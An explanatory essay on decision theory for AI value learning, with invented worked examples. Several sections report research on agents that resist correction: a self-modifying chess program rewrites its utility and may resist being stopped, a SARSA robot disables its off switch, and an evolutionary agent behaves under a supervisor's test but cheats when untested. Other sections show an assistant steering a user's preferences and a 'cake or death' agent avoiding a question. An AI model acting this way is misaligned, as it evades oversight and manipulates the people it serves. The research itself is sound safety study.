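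Suppose accepting and writing the comments is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting but not writing them is worth 0 (the numbers are invented). If the professor assumes he will make the best later choice, accepting scores 10, so he should accept. If he correctly predicts that he won't write the comments, accepting scores 0, so he should decline. If he will write them with probability $p$, accepting scores $10p$, so he should accept only if $p$ is above 0.6.

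*Possibilists* hold that the professor ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him. *Actualists* hold that he ought to decline, because of what would happen if he accepted. Possibilists mainly object that actualism excuses people too easily. Only the professor's own laziness would keep him from writing the comments, and if foreseeing that laziness cancels his duty to help, he can have fewer duties simply by being less reliable.

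The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the main objection to possibilism, that following its advice can lead to the worst outcome. Suppose that agreeing and then failing to write is worth −100 instead of 0. Then accepting beats declining only if $p$ is above about 96%, but a possibilist's verdict doesn't depend on $p$. Possibilists answer that the professor has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline if he isn't going to write. They can also agree that a friend should advise him to decline. Fred Feldman compares this to instructing a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right.

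Christopher Woodard presses the objection with a case where only the agent's own interests are at stake. Smith would benefit from a trip, but she is afraid of flying and won't board the plane if she buys a ticket. It seems odd to tell her that this has no bearing on whether to buy one. Michael Zimmerman replies that boarding is within her control, so she ought to buy the ticket and board.

Actualism also has a technical problem. A simple version of the theory implies that the professor ought to accept and write, because that is better than declining. It also implies that he ought to decline, and he can't do both. Jackson and Pargetter themselves wrote that no ethical theory should make it impossible to do everything one ought to do, but according to the encyclopedia, their version of actualism does this. *Probabilism* proposes an alternative to both views, based on the idea that the future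 is open, and argues that this alternative can reconcile the conflicting intuitions.

A planner's score is an average over what will happen, so it should use the probability that the professor will write, even if he would be at fault for not writing. It doesn't have to settle what he is obliged to do. But the possibilist's complaint is a useful warning against treating $p$ as fixed when the planner can change it. Suppose the professor could accept and ask a colleague to chase him every day, which would raise $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 but subtract 1 for the annoyance. This scores $0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8$, which beats both declining and accepting without help. Similarly, if the ticket assistant expects to misunderstand the user at lunch, it should consider asking for the answer in writing before it gives up on the flexible ticket.

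### Three ways to value the future

A machine that can rewrite itself faces a harder version of the professor's problem, because its present action may determine what its later self wants. Everitt and colleagues compare the ignorant and realistic agents described earlier with a third kind, which they call hedonistic. Let $u_{\text{now}}$ be its utility function at the time of the decision, and $u_{\text{next}}$ the one it will have after the action. Let $\pi$ be its present policy, and $\pi'$ the policy it will have after the action. In simplified notation, the scores are

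$$Q_{\text{hedonistic}}=E\big[u_{\text{next}}+\gamma V_{\text{hedonistic}}(\pi)\big]$$

$$Q_{\text{ignorant}}=E\big[u_{\text{now}}+\gamma V_{\text{ignorant}}(\pi)\big]$$

$$Q_{\text{realistic}}=E\big[u_{\text{now}}+\gamma V_{\text{realistic}}(\pi')\big]$$

Here $V$ is the value of everything that happens afterwards. The ignorant and realistic agents calculate $V$ with $u_{\text{now}}$, however far ahead they look. The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.

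The paper's example is a chess program that gets its utility from winning. A bug in the text interface lets it type a command, instead of a move, that changes its utility function to 1 in every situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\gamma$ is 0.9, that ordinary play gives an average utility of 0.5 per step, and that the modified program would move carelessly and average 0.1 by the original utility function. A constant utility of $x$ per step then adds up to $x/(1-0.9)=10x$.

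| Agent | Keeps playing | Rewrites its utility | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Leaves it alone |

The hedonistic program gives itself the maximum score at every step. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is an optimal policy for any hedonistic agent, since no policy can score higher. They worry that such an agent might then act only to survive and keep its false score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant program predicts that the change won't affect how well it plays, so it might type the command by accident and ruin its play.

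For the realistic agent, they prove that if it starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. If the agent adopted a policy that would choose badly after some observation, its expected value now would be lower, because every observation has a positive probability in their model. An agent choosing optimally therefore wouldn't adopt that policy. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

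The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, and it assumes that the agent knows which actions would modify it and how. It also doesn't stop the program from tampering with the chessboard software to make it report false wins. Preserving behaviour isn't always good, either. Everitt and colleagues note that exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run, so a realistic agent whose designers made it explore may modify itself to stop exploring.

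### Q-learning and SARSA

Ordinary learning algorithms also contain a forecast of the agent's later choices, although designers may not think of it that way. Many of them learn a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action. After each step, the algorithm moves this number towards the reward $r$ it has just received plus an estimate of what will follow from the next state $s'$. Q-learning and SARSA use different estimates:

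$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

$$\text{SARSA:}\quad r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best next action, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes. The two methods normally learn the same values if the agent gradually stops experimenting, but they can learn different values if something else interferes with the agent's actions.

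Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied this case in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. In their model, a supervisor or a fault may replace the action chosen by the agent's policy before that action takes effect. They proved that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if actions were never replaced, even though many are replaced during learning. This happens because the formula uses the best next action, not the one the supervisor imposes.

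Suppose a robot can walk down a corridor to a goal worth 10, but half the time a supervisor stops it on the way. It could first disable its off switch, which subtracts 1. Q-learning values the corridor at 10 and disabling the switch at 9, so it leaves the switch alone. SARSA values the corridor at 5 because the supervisor stops half of its attempts, so it disables the switch.

Langlois and Everitt used a similar off-switch task and another in which the agent can drink whisky on the way to its goal. The whisky gives a small reward but makes many later actions random. They also tested "virtual SARSA", which draws the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the one that took effect, and an evolutionary method that adjusts whole policies to earn more reward.

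| Algorithm | Disables its off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | No | Yes |
| SARSA with actual actions | Yes | No |
| Evolutionary method | Yes | No |

None of the four algorithms did what a designer would want in both tasks. Ignoring interference leads an algorithm to leave its off switch alone, but also to drink the whisky. The designer can sometimes fix this by choosing what counts as interference. If Q-learning records the action the agent intended and treats the drunken stumble as part of the environment's response, it will learn to avoid the whisky too.

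The results also show that the difference between the methods depends on whether the forecast of the next action includes the supervisor's override. Jan Leike and colleagues had suggested that it depended on whether a method was *on-policy*, like SARSA, which learns the value of the policy it is following, or *off-policy*, like Q-learning, which learns about a different one. But virtual SARSA is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning.

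Another of their experiments shows how much an accurate forecast can achieve. The agent chooses between doing a task in reality and in a simulation, but 10% of the time, at random, it gets the other one. In reality, doing the task properly earns 2 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3. In the simulation, the same actions earn 0 and 1. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the agent would exploit the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent receives −3. The averages below follow from these numbers.

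| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −2.6 |
| SARSA with actual actions | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 0.6 |
| Evolutionary method | Reality | Behaves | Cheats | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always did the task properly would average 1.8. SARSA takes account of overrides at future steps, so it avoids the supervisor by staying in the simulation. The evolutionary method behaves well when the supervisor is testing it and cheats when it is not being tested. All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the behaviour in the table. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the best to have, because they cheat openly and the supervisor can see that the reward is wrong.

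These results show that an agent can learn in a world where people override it without learning to avoid being overridden. But the environments were tiny, and the convergence proofs apply to algorithms that store a separate number for every state and action and try every combination indefinitely. The results don't establish that a large neural network trained with some version of Q-learning would leave its off switch alone.

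### Why good foresight and frozen values produce resistance

The delivery robot avoided its user when it combined an accurate forecast with a fixed 60/40 average. A small change to Good's proof shows why the problem is general.

Let $\bar u(a)$ be the value of action $a$ under the agent's present average of the value hypotheses. Suppose that an observation $e_k$ will tell the agent something about what people want and nothing else, and that the agent will then choose $a_k$, the best action by its new probabilities. An agent with a frozen average scores the observation at

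$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\bar u(a_k)\;\le\;\max_a \bar u(a)$$

The right-hand side is what the agent gets by choosing now. No action can beat its present favourite by its present standard, so every branch in which it changes its mind looks like a loss and none looks like a gain. This reverses Good's inequality. The better the agent forecasts its changes of mind, the more accurately it calculates this imaginary loss.

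For the ticket assistant, the frozen averages are 14 for the early train and 11.5 for the late one. If it can still choose its train after lunch, it expects to hear "dinner" 30% of the time and switch to the late train, so it scores the lunch conversation at $0.7 \times 14 + 0.3 \times 11.5 = 13.25$. That is 0.75 below the early train's 14, so it would give up as much as 0.75 to avoid the conversation, whereas a joint planner would give up as much as 4.5 to have it.

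A designer could remove the resistance by making the agent's forecast less accurate, as Q-learning does for overrides. That might be a reasonable safety measure, but the agent would still have no reason to seek information, and it might overlook real dangers such as the whisky. The designer could instead have the agent judge each outcome by the values it will have at the time. This also removes the resistance, but it gives the agent a reason to acquire values that are easy to satisfy.

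Joint planning keeps the accurate forecast but replaces the frozen average with Dewey's fixed function $U$. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents then favours learning. An assistant that judges its actions by $U$ would refuse to modify itself in a way that stopped it listening at lunch, because it would then do worse by $U$.

However, the same foresight would lead the assistant to protect any mistake in $U$. If the designers had written a rule that treats a user's silence as approval, the assistant would expect a corrected version of itself to score worse under the mistaken rule, so it would have a reason to keep the rule.

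## How correlations between values and the world change an action's score

An agent can forecast its later choices perfectly and still score an action wrongly if it treats human values and facts about the world as independent. What people want often varies with what the world is like. A joint distribution over values and facts captures this connection, but separate distributions omit it, even if both are accurate.

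### The covariance term

Suppose an action will produce $X$ units of something that people value at $\theta$ per unit, and the agent is unsure of both numbers. The action's score is the average of their product, $E[\theta X]$. The covariance of $\theta$ and $X$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,X)=E\big[(\theta-E[\theta])(X-E[X])\big]=E[\theta X]-E[\theta]E[X]$$

where the second step comes from multiplying out the brackets. Rearranging gives

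$$E[\theta X]=E[\theta]\,E[X]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,X)$$

An agent that multiplies the two averages leaves out the last term.

In a constructed example, an assistant has to order a drink for its user before it knows the weather. On a hot day, the user would value a cold drink at 10, but the shop will have sold out. On a cool day, the shop will have cold drinks, but the user would value one at 0. Hot and cool days are equally likely, so the average value of a cold drink is 5 and the average number delivered is 0.5. Their product is 2.5, which is higher than the value of a tea, which is 1 in any weather. But ordering the cold drink never gives the user anything of value, so its true score is 0, and the assistant should order the tea.

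If the shop instead stocks cold drinks only on hot days, both averages stay the same, but the true score is 5.

| | Hot day | Cool day | Product of averages | Covariance | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold out when hot | $10\times0$ | $0\times1$ | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| In stock only when hot | $10\times1$ | $0\times0$ | 2.5 | +2.5 | 5 |

The size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. Here these are 5 and 0.5, so the error of 2.5 is the largest possible. If the agent is certain of either $\theta$ or $X$, the covariance is zero.

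Most actions affect several things that people care about, each with its own $\theta_k$ and $X_k$. The score then has one covariance for each:

$$\text{Score}=\sum_k\Big(E[\theta_k]E[X_k]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_k,X_k)\Big)$$

The average-reward theorem assumes independence, which makes all of these covariances zero. Ignoring them changes the agent's choice only if they differ between actions. If they lowered every action's score by 2, the ranking would stay the same. The assistant went wrong because the cold drink had a covariance of −2.5 and the tea had none.

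### A common cause

The weather affects both what the user wants and what the shop has. Once the assistant knows the weather, the two are no longer linked, so it can score the order separately for each kind of weather and then average. Suppose the user values a cold drink at 10 on hot days and 2 on cool days, and the shop has one on 20% of hot days and 90% of cool days. The correct score is

$$0.5\times(10\times0.2)+0.5\times(2\times0.9)=1.9$$

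The product of the averages is $6\times0.55=3.3$. The cold drink now does beat the tea, but by much less than the product suggests.

This method works only if the designer has thought of the common cause, or the agent can learn about it. A public holiday, for example, changes both what people want and which shops are open.

The same mistake also distorts the value of information. In the original example, a weather forecast is worth nothing, because tea is the better order either way. But suppose the assistant treats demand and supply as independent, so a forecast changes its estimate of what the user wants but not of what the shop has. It expects to score $10\times0.5=5$ by ordering the cold drink on a hot day and 1 by ordering tea on a cool day, for an average of 3. That is 0.5 more than it expects without the forecast, so it would give up as much as 0.5 for information that can't help.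 (An AI can also create correlations by its own actions, which the next section covers.)

### Evidence that links values to facts

Two unknowns with no common cause can become correlated when the agent observes something that depends on both. Suppose a self-driving car sees its owner, who knows the local roads, take the long road to work. The owner may like its scenery, the short road may be blocked, or both may be true. Before seeing this, the car gave each explanation a probability of one half and treated them as independent, so all four combinations had a probability of one quarter. An owner who didn't care about scenery would have taken the short road if it was open. The car can therefore rule out that combination, which leaves the other three with a probability of one third each.

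The car now considers the short road. If it is open, it saves time worth 17, but an owner who likes the scenery loses 18 by missing it. If it is blocked, the car has to turn back and take the long road after all, which costs 1. (These numbers are constructed too.)

| Owner likes scenery | Short road | Value of trying it | Correct probability | Probability from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Open | −1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
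| Yes | Blocked | −1 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| No | Blocked | −1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| No | Open | 17 | 0 | 1/9 |

The short road is worth −1 in every case that the evidence allows, so its score is −1. But suppose one part of the car's software correctly estimates a two-thirds chance that the owner likes scenery, and another correctly estimates a two-thirds chance that the road is blocked. If the planner multiplies these probabilities, it assigns a probability of one ninth to the combination that the owner's choice ruled out, in which the short road would be worth 17. The score becomes $(17-8)/9=+1$, and the car takes the short road.

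Learning more about the roads can make this planner's mistake worse. If the car finds out that the short road is open, it should conclude that the owner likes the scenery, since nothing else would explain the choice. The short road should therefore still score −1. The planner with separate estimates leaves the chance of liking scenery at two thirds, so it scores the short road at $17-18\times\tfrac23=5$.

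The correct answer depends on how reliably the owner chooses. Suppose an owner who didn't care about scenery would still take the long road with probability $\varepsilon$ when the short one was open, perhaps out of habit. The score of the short road is then

$$\frac{17\varepsilon-3}{3+\varepsilon}$$

which is positive if $\varepsilon$ is above about 18%. So the car needs a view on how people choose as well as on roads and tastes.

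### People who don't know the facts

The car's owner knew which roads were open, but people often act on false beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post republished in the Alignment Forum's series on value learning, describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A system that assumed the person knew it was closed would conclude they wanted something else, such as a walk. Similarly, someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. An AI needs to distinguish these cases because it should correct a false belief but respect an unusual preference.

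Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last possible day. Under a model in which people choose well apart from random errors, it was very probable after six days of waiting that the person didn't care about the task. That probability never became high under another model, which allowed for the kind of discounting that makes people reverse their preferences as a reward gets closer.

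Good predictions don't guarantee that a model has the right values. If someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100, a model in which they enjoy boring work will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that has the right goal but makes a few small errors could predict less accurately.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) jointly estimates a person's reward function, the person's beliefs about how the world works, and how it really works. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), simulated users acted on mistaken beliefs about their environment. A standard method that assumed those beliefs were correct learned the wrong rewards, but it learned accurate ones after the researchers estimated what the users believed.

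### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from irrationality

People also reason badly from the beliefs they have. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an AI could infer if it knew exactly what a person would do in every situation. They model the person as a reward function $R$ plus a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The AI observes only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

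Any reward function $R$ can produce any policy $\pi$ given a suitable planner, such as one that returns $\pi$ whatever $R$ is. So if the AI makes no assumptions about how people plan, it can't learn what they want from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever the AI then does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

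One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every outcome is worth 0) | By fixed rules that ignore what they want |
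| To do exactly what they do (each such action pays 1) | By taking the action that pays most now |
| Not to do what they do (each such action pays −1) | By taking the action that pays least now |

They also prove that if a sensible explanation $(p,R)$ fits a person's behaviour, so does the opposite explanation, in which the person wants $-R$ but plans in a way that always works against it. The two explanations are about equally simple. If the AI gave them equal probability, every action would have an average value of $0.5R+0.5(-R)=0$, and the AI would have no reason to prefer one action to another.

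Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any sensible explanation must be more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify many biases in detail. For instance, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. The mirror-image result doesn't depend on it, but both depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign have short programs.

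Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour. A perverse planner who loved the scenery would say that they hated it. The AI therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about values or rationality that can't come from observation alone. They point out that people judge each other's motives and often agree, so people must share some of these assumptions. Even a weak assumption, such as that people choose better options more often than worse ones, would exclude the mirror image. It is harder to find assumptions that also deal with the subtler biases. Skalse and Abate (2024) say in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is practically impossible for a simple model to capture how preferences lead to behaviour. They work out how far a person's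 behaviour can depart from each standard model before that model leads to wrong conclusions about the reward.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, show how a learner can find out what someone wants even when the person is wrong about the world. Developers often show people pairs of short clips of an agent and ask which they prefer. Suppose a robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and each step lowers its score by 1. One clip shows a single step to the left edge, and the other shows two steps towards the treasure. Most people would choose the longer clip. But someone who believed that leaving by the left edge brought the robot back on the right, next to the treasure, would choose the shorter one.

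Marklund and Van Roy assume that people judge a clip by the rewards it shows plus what they expect to follow:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

Here $r$ is the person's reward function, and $V(s_T)$ is the future reward the person expects, perhaps wrongly, from the state where the clip ends. The learner estimates $r$ and $V$ separately, so the person's false belief about the left edge produces a high $V$ there without changing $r$. A method that assumed the person's beliefs were correct would infer that the person wanted the robot at the left edge.

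The two quantities can be separated because $V$ depends only on where a clip ends. If two clips end in the same state, $V$ cancels, and the person's choice depends only on the rewards shown. Marklund and Van Roy prove more generally that if $r$ and $V$ together account for someone's preferences between clips, then $r$ correctly ranks whole futures. The proof assumes that the person has a reward function, compares clips by imagining how each would continue, and expects the effects of any clip to fade eventually. The last assumption may not hold for irreversible damage.

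They tested the method on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated people who wanted the robot in the top right corner. One believed that the robot could pass through an outer wall and reappear on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from both people's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the true rewards run from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when the two clips being compared ended in the same state.

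The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the test shows that the calculation works but not that real people choose this way. The method doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it makes a normative assumption that people prefer the clip that looks better given their beliefs, even if those beliefs are false.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows what can happen without this separation. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but believe they are healthier. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. The paper proves that a standard way of learning rewards from clips can treat everything a person expects to be useful as good in itself.

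Even a small confusion of this kind can do great harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching a goal worth 20 takes 38 steps of waiting, worth 0 each, and one step of unpleasant preparation, worth −1. Including the goal step, a full cycle has 40 steps and averages $19/40$, or about 0.48 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward function gives preparation a value of +1 because people keep choosing it. The full cycle then scores $21/40$, or about 0.53 per step, while preparing scores 1. The agent therefore prepares forever and never reaches the goal, for a true average of −1 per step.

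A reward function learned this way already includes the person's beliefs about what leads to what. When the agent combines it with its own forecast, the person's mistaken beliefs still affect the score as if they were values, no matter how accurate that forecast is.

### Reading values from the state of the world

The link between values and facts also gives an AI evidence about what people want, because people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Alice sends to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest route, and Alice forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But the robot can see that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, so it can infer that she has been taking care to avoid it.

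Their method scores each set of reward parameters $\theta$ by how likely it makes the room that the robot finds, $s_0$:

$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{pasts ending in }s_0}p(\text{past}\mid\theta)$$

The robot simulates everything Alice might have done before it arrived, assuming that she usually chooses better actions but sometimes makes mistakes. It then picks the $\theta$ that makes the room's current state most likely, and acts on a weighted sum of the reward given by $\theta$ and the reward given by its instructions.

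As a simplified example, suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that Alice cares about the vase. If she cares, she never breaks it. If she doesn't, she has a 30% chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room. If the vase is intact after one crossing, the probability that she cares rises to $1/(1+0.7)$, or 59%. If it is still intact after ten, the probability is $1/(1+0.7^{10})$, or 97%.

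In Shah and colleagues' test, a robot that followed only its instructions walked over the vase, while a robot using their method went around it. Two simpler methods, which penalise the robot for changing things or for making states unreachable, also protected this vase. They did better than the new method when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have gone. That vase would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so a robot that used the new method and knew where Alice had started learned nothing about her preference and broke the vase. When the robot considered every possible starting point, Alice would have walked by the vase from some of them, and the robot left it alone.

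The inference also depends on how long the robot thinks Alice has been there. If she has picked two apples in a few minutes, she probably wants apples. If the robot wrongly believes that she has had all day, it will conclude that she hardly cares about them. Shah and colleagues also note that people like some things about the world that they didn't bring about. People want oxygen in the air, but they didn't put it there, so the robot wouldn't learn that preference with this method.

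These experiments used small grid worlds, and the researchers told the robot how the world worked and which features might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both kinds of information with learned models. Its system reproduced a skill for a simulated robot from a single snapshot of that skill being performed well. This is progress on computation, but a snapshot of one skill is much easier to interpret than a snapshot of a home or office that several people with different aims have changed.

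### Averaging before or after the facts are known

Every score so far averages the value of final outcomes. Dietrich and Jabarian (2019), in *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, point out that this is only one way to combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about values. The alternatives give different scores if risk might be bad in itself under the right values.

Suppose an assistant can send one of two parcels. The blue parcel will certainly arrive, but the user is equally likely to value its contents at 4 or 0. The red parcel contains something the user certainly values at 4, but it has a 50% chance of getting lost, which is worth 0. Both parcels give an even chance of 4 or 0. Suppose also that the user dislikes risk under every value hypothesis, and rates such a gamble at 1 instead of its average of 2. (The numbers are Dietrich and Jabarian's, and the parcels are added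 for illustration.)

*Ex-post* evaluation values each final outcome as if the assistant knew everything, then averages those values, which gives both parcels a score of 2. *Ex-ante* evaluation keeps all the uncertainty together and evaluates the whole gamble under each value hypothesis, which gives both parcels a score of 1. Of the two mixed approaches, one treats the values as known and the facts as uncertain, and the other does the reverse. Dietrich and Jabarian call the first "standard" because earlier writers on moral uncertainty took it for granted.

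| What the evaluator imagines knowing | Blue parcel (values uncertain) | Red parcel (facts uncertain) |
|---|---|---|
| Values and facts (ex-post) | 2 | 2 |
| Neither (ex-ante) | 1 | 1 |
| Values only (standard) | 2 | 1 |
| Facts only (reverse) | 1 | 2 |

The standard approach ranks the blue parcel higher, the reverse approach ranks the red one higher, and the other two rank them equally. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all such approaches agree if and only if the agent is certain that a gamble is worth exactly the average value of its outcomes. They don't say which approach is right.

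The formula for joint planning and the proof of Good's theorem are both ex-post. An AI that scores actions this way can still account for people's dislike of risk if the outcomes include what they dislike about it, such as anxiety while waiting. But if people think a gamble is worse than the average of its outcomes even when those outcomes include everything that happens, an ex-post score will leave this out.

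Dietrich and Jabarian's formulas also multiply the probability of an outcome by the probability of a value hypothesis, which would again give the drinks order the incorrect score of 2.5. Replacing that product with the joint probability of the outcome and the value hypothesis is enough to correct the ex-post version.

### Why value hypotheses need a common scale

All of these averages need the value hypotheses to share a scale, which a person's behaviour doesn't determine, as the flight example showed. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish this ambiguity from one that an experimenter can remove by watching the person in a well-chosen set of environments. No choice of environments reveals the scale. They argue that the scale ambiguity is in some ways superficial. That is right for an agent that has settled on one reward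 function, but not for one that averages over several.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) describes a lottery winner deciding where to donate. The winner gives a probability of 0.4 to an impartial moral theory and 0.6 to one that favours family.

| | Impartial theory (0.4) | Family theory (0.6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to a malaria charity | 1,000 | 40 | 424 |
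| Give to family | 10 | 60 | 40 |

Giving to charity scores much higher with these numbers, but nothing in the family theory requires them to be 40 and 60 instead of 4,000 and 6,000. With the larger numbers, giving to charity averages 2,800 and giving to family averages 3,604, so the winner should give to family. The answer changes once we multiply the family theory's numbers by more than 33. Makins calls this the Scale Problem. There is also a Reference Problem, which is that "better" may mean such different things in two theories that no conversion between them makes sense.

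Even with a shared scale, a very unlikely hypothesis can dominate the average. Suppose a courier robot assigns a 0.1% probability to the hypothesis that a user would regard ringing the doorbell as a disaster worth −1,000. That hypothesis lowers the score of ringing by 1, which is as much as a successful delivery is worth. Makins calls this *swamping*. He also notes that it comes from the same sensitivity to stakes that makes expected value attractive. For example, people wear seat belts because a crash could be very bad, even though it is unlikely.

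Makins's remedy is for the agent to ask how much it would want an option if a given theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to the option. The answers all express one agent's desires, so they share a scale, and they can stay moderate even if a theory assigns huge values. An AI working for someone else would have to get these answers from that person. This would again involve gambles over both outcomes and tastes, like the ones Houlding's shopper had to judge, and the problem of interpreting what people say.

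Some decisions don't need a common scale. In the road example, the short road is worse than the long one in every case the evidence allows. Multiplying the values in any of these cases by a positive number can't change that, so the car can choose the long road without knowing how a scenery lover's loss compares with anyone else's. The car that multiplied separate probabilities also gave weight to a fourth case, which the evidence rules out and in which the short road is better, so its choice depended on the scale used for each case.

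## When the AI can influence what it learns about human values

The correlations in the drinks and road examples existed before the AI did anything. An AI can also create a correlation itself, for instance by persuading its user to want whatever it can most easily supply.

Suppose an assistant is arranging dinner for a user who is equally likely to want pizza or lasagne. The assistant can get excellent pizza, worth 10 to a user who wants pizza, but its lasagne is worth only 4 to a user who wants lasagne. The wrong dish is worth 0. The assistant could ask which dish the user wants, which reveals a preference the user already has. It could wait until the user is exhausted and will say yes to anything, then ask, "Pizza as usual?", which changes the answer without changing the preference. Or it could show the user pictures of pizza all afternoon until the user really wants pizza.

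A joint planner weights each value hypothesis by $P(u\mid h)$, the probability that hypothesis will have at the end of the history. Suppose the designers' rule for setting that probability is to believe whatever the user says just before dinner.

| What the assistant does | Its score | Value by the user's morning preference | Value by the user's evening preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a neutral question | 7 | 7 | 7 |
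| Asks the leading question | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Changes the user's taste | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The assistant scores higher by influencing the user than by asking honestly. Weighting by later beliefs fixed the problem with the frozen average, but it also gives the assistant a reason to steer those beliefs towards values that are easy to satisfy.

A better model of people removes the assistant's reason to ask the leading question. If the assistant knows that an exhausted user always says yes, it learns nothing from a yes, and the odds stay at 50/50. Pizza is then worth 5 on average, so the neutral question scores higher. But a better model doesn't solve the third case, because a user whose taste has changed is telling the truth at dinner. The assistant needs a rule for whether the morning's preference or the evening's counts.

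### Cake or death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studied agents that use their current values to influence which values they will have later. Such an agent could question people when they are tired, or choose whom to ask. It could also choose which hypothetical cases to present. People react differently to diverting a train onto someone and to pushing someone in front of it, though the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from simple examples could therefore pick the example that leads to the values it prefers.

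His main example comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent doesn't know whether it should bake someone a cake or kill people, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can make one cake or cause three deaths. Each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to produce. The agent can also ask which is right, and will fully accept the answer.

In the naive version, the agent judges its later actions by today's odds, which is the frozen average again. If it asks, it expects to make one cake half the time, worth $0.5\times1$, and to cause three deaths half the time, worth $0.5\times3$, for an average of 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Hudson (2025) describes a similar problem in training, where a partly learned goal often gives an AI a reason to avoid further changes to that goal, since it can usually achieve the goal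 better by continuing to pursue it.

An agent that uses its later beliefs scores asking at $0.5\times1+0.5\times3=2$, so it asks. But suppose it has already worked out that the answer will be "cake". Asking then scores only 1, because it will make one cake. If it doesn't ask, its odds stay at 50/50, and causing three deaths still scores 1.5. So the agent avoids the question and kills three people, although it knows the answer would be "cake". Armstrong calls this the sophisticated version of the problem. If the choice were instead between three cakes and one death, asking would score 3 and not asking 1.5, so the agent would give up to 1.5 in expected value to hear the answer.

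An agent with ordinary Bayesian beliefs can't get into this position. If it expects to be sure of something later, it should be sure of it now, as in the ticket example. More generally, its average later probability for any claim equals its present one. Armstrong requires the same for each value hypothesis, whatever action the agent takes, and calls this *conservation of expected ethics*.

That condition is too weak. Suppose the agent knows that it can make three of one thing and one of the other, but not which is which. If it learns only which is easier, it will make three of that, for a score of $0.5\times3=1.5$. Now suppose a reliable source will tell it, if asked, that the right option is the harder one. After asking, it would make one of the harder thing, for a score of 1, so it avoids the source. Yet its average probability for "cake" is one half whether or not it asks, because cake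 is equally likely to be the easier or the harder option.

The stronger condition is that the average must stay the same given any fact $f$:

$$E[P(u\mid f,\text{later evidence})\mid f,a]=P(u\mid f)$$

An agent that meets this condition and knows what the source would say already gives no weight to killing if killing is easy, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen. Armstrong didn't know how to design such an agent, and wasn't sure whether the condition was too strong to be useful.

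He also offered a cruder method that compensates the agent for changes in its values. When the agent switches from utility function $u$ to $v$, its new utility is

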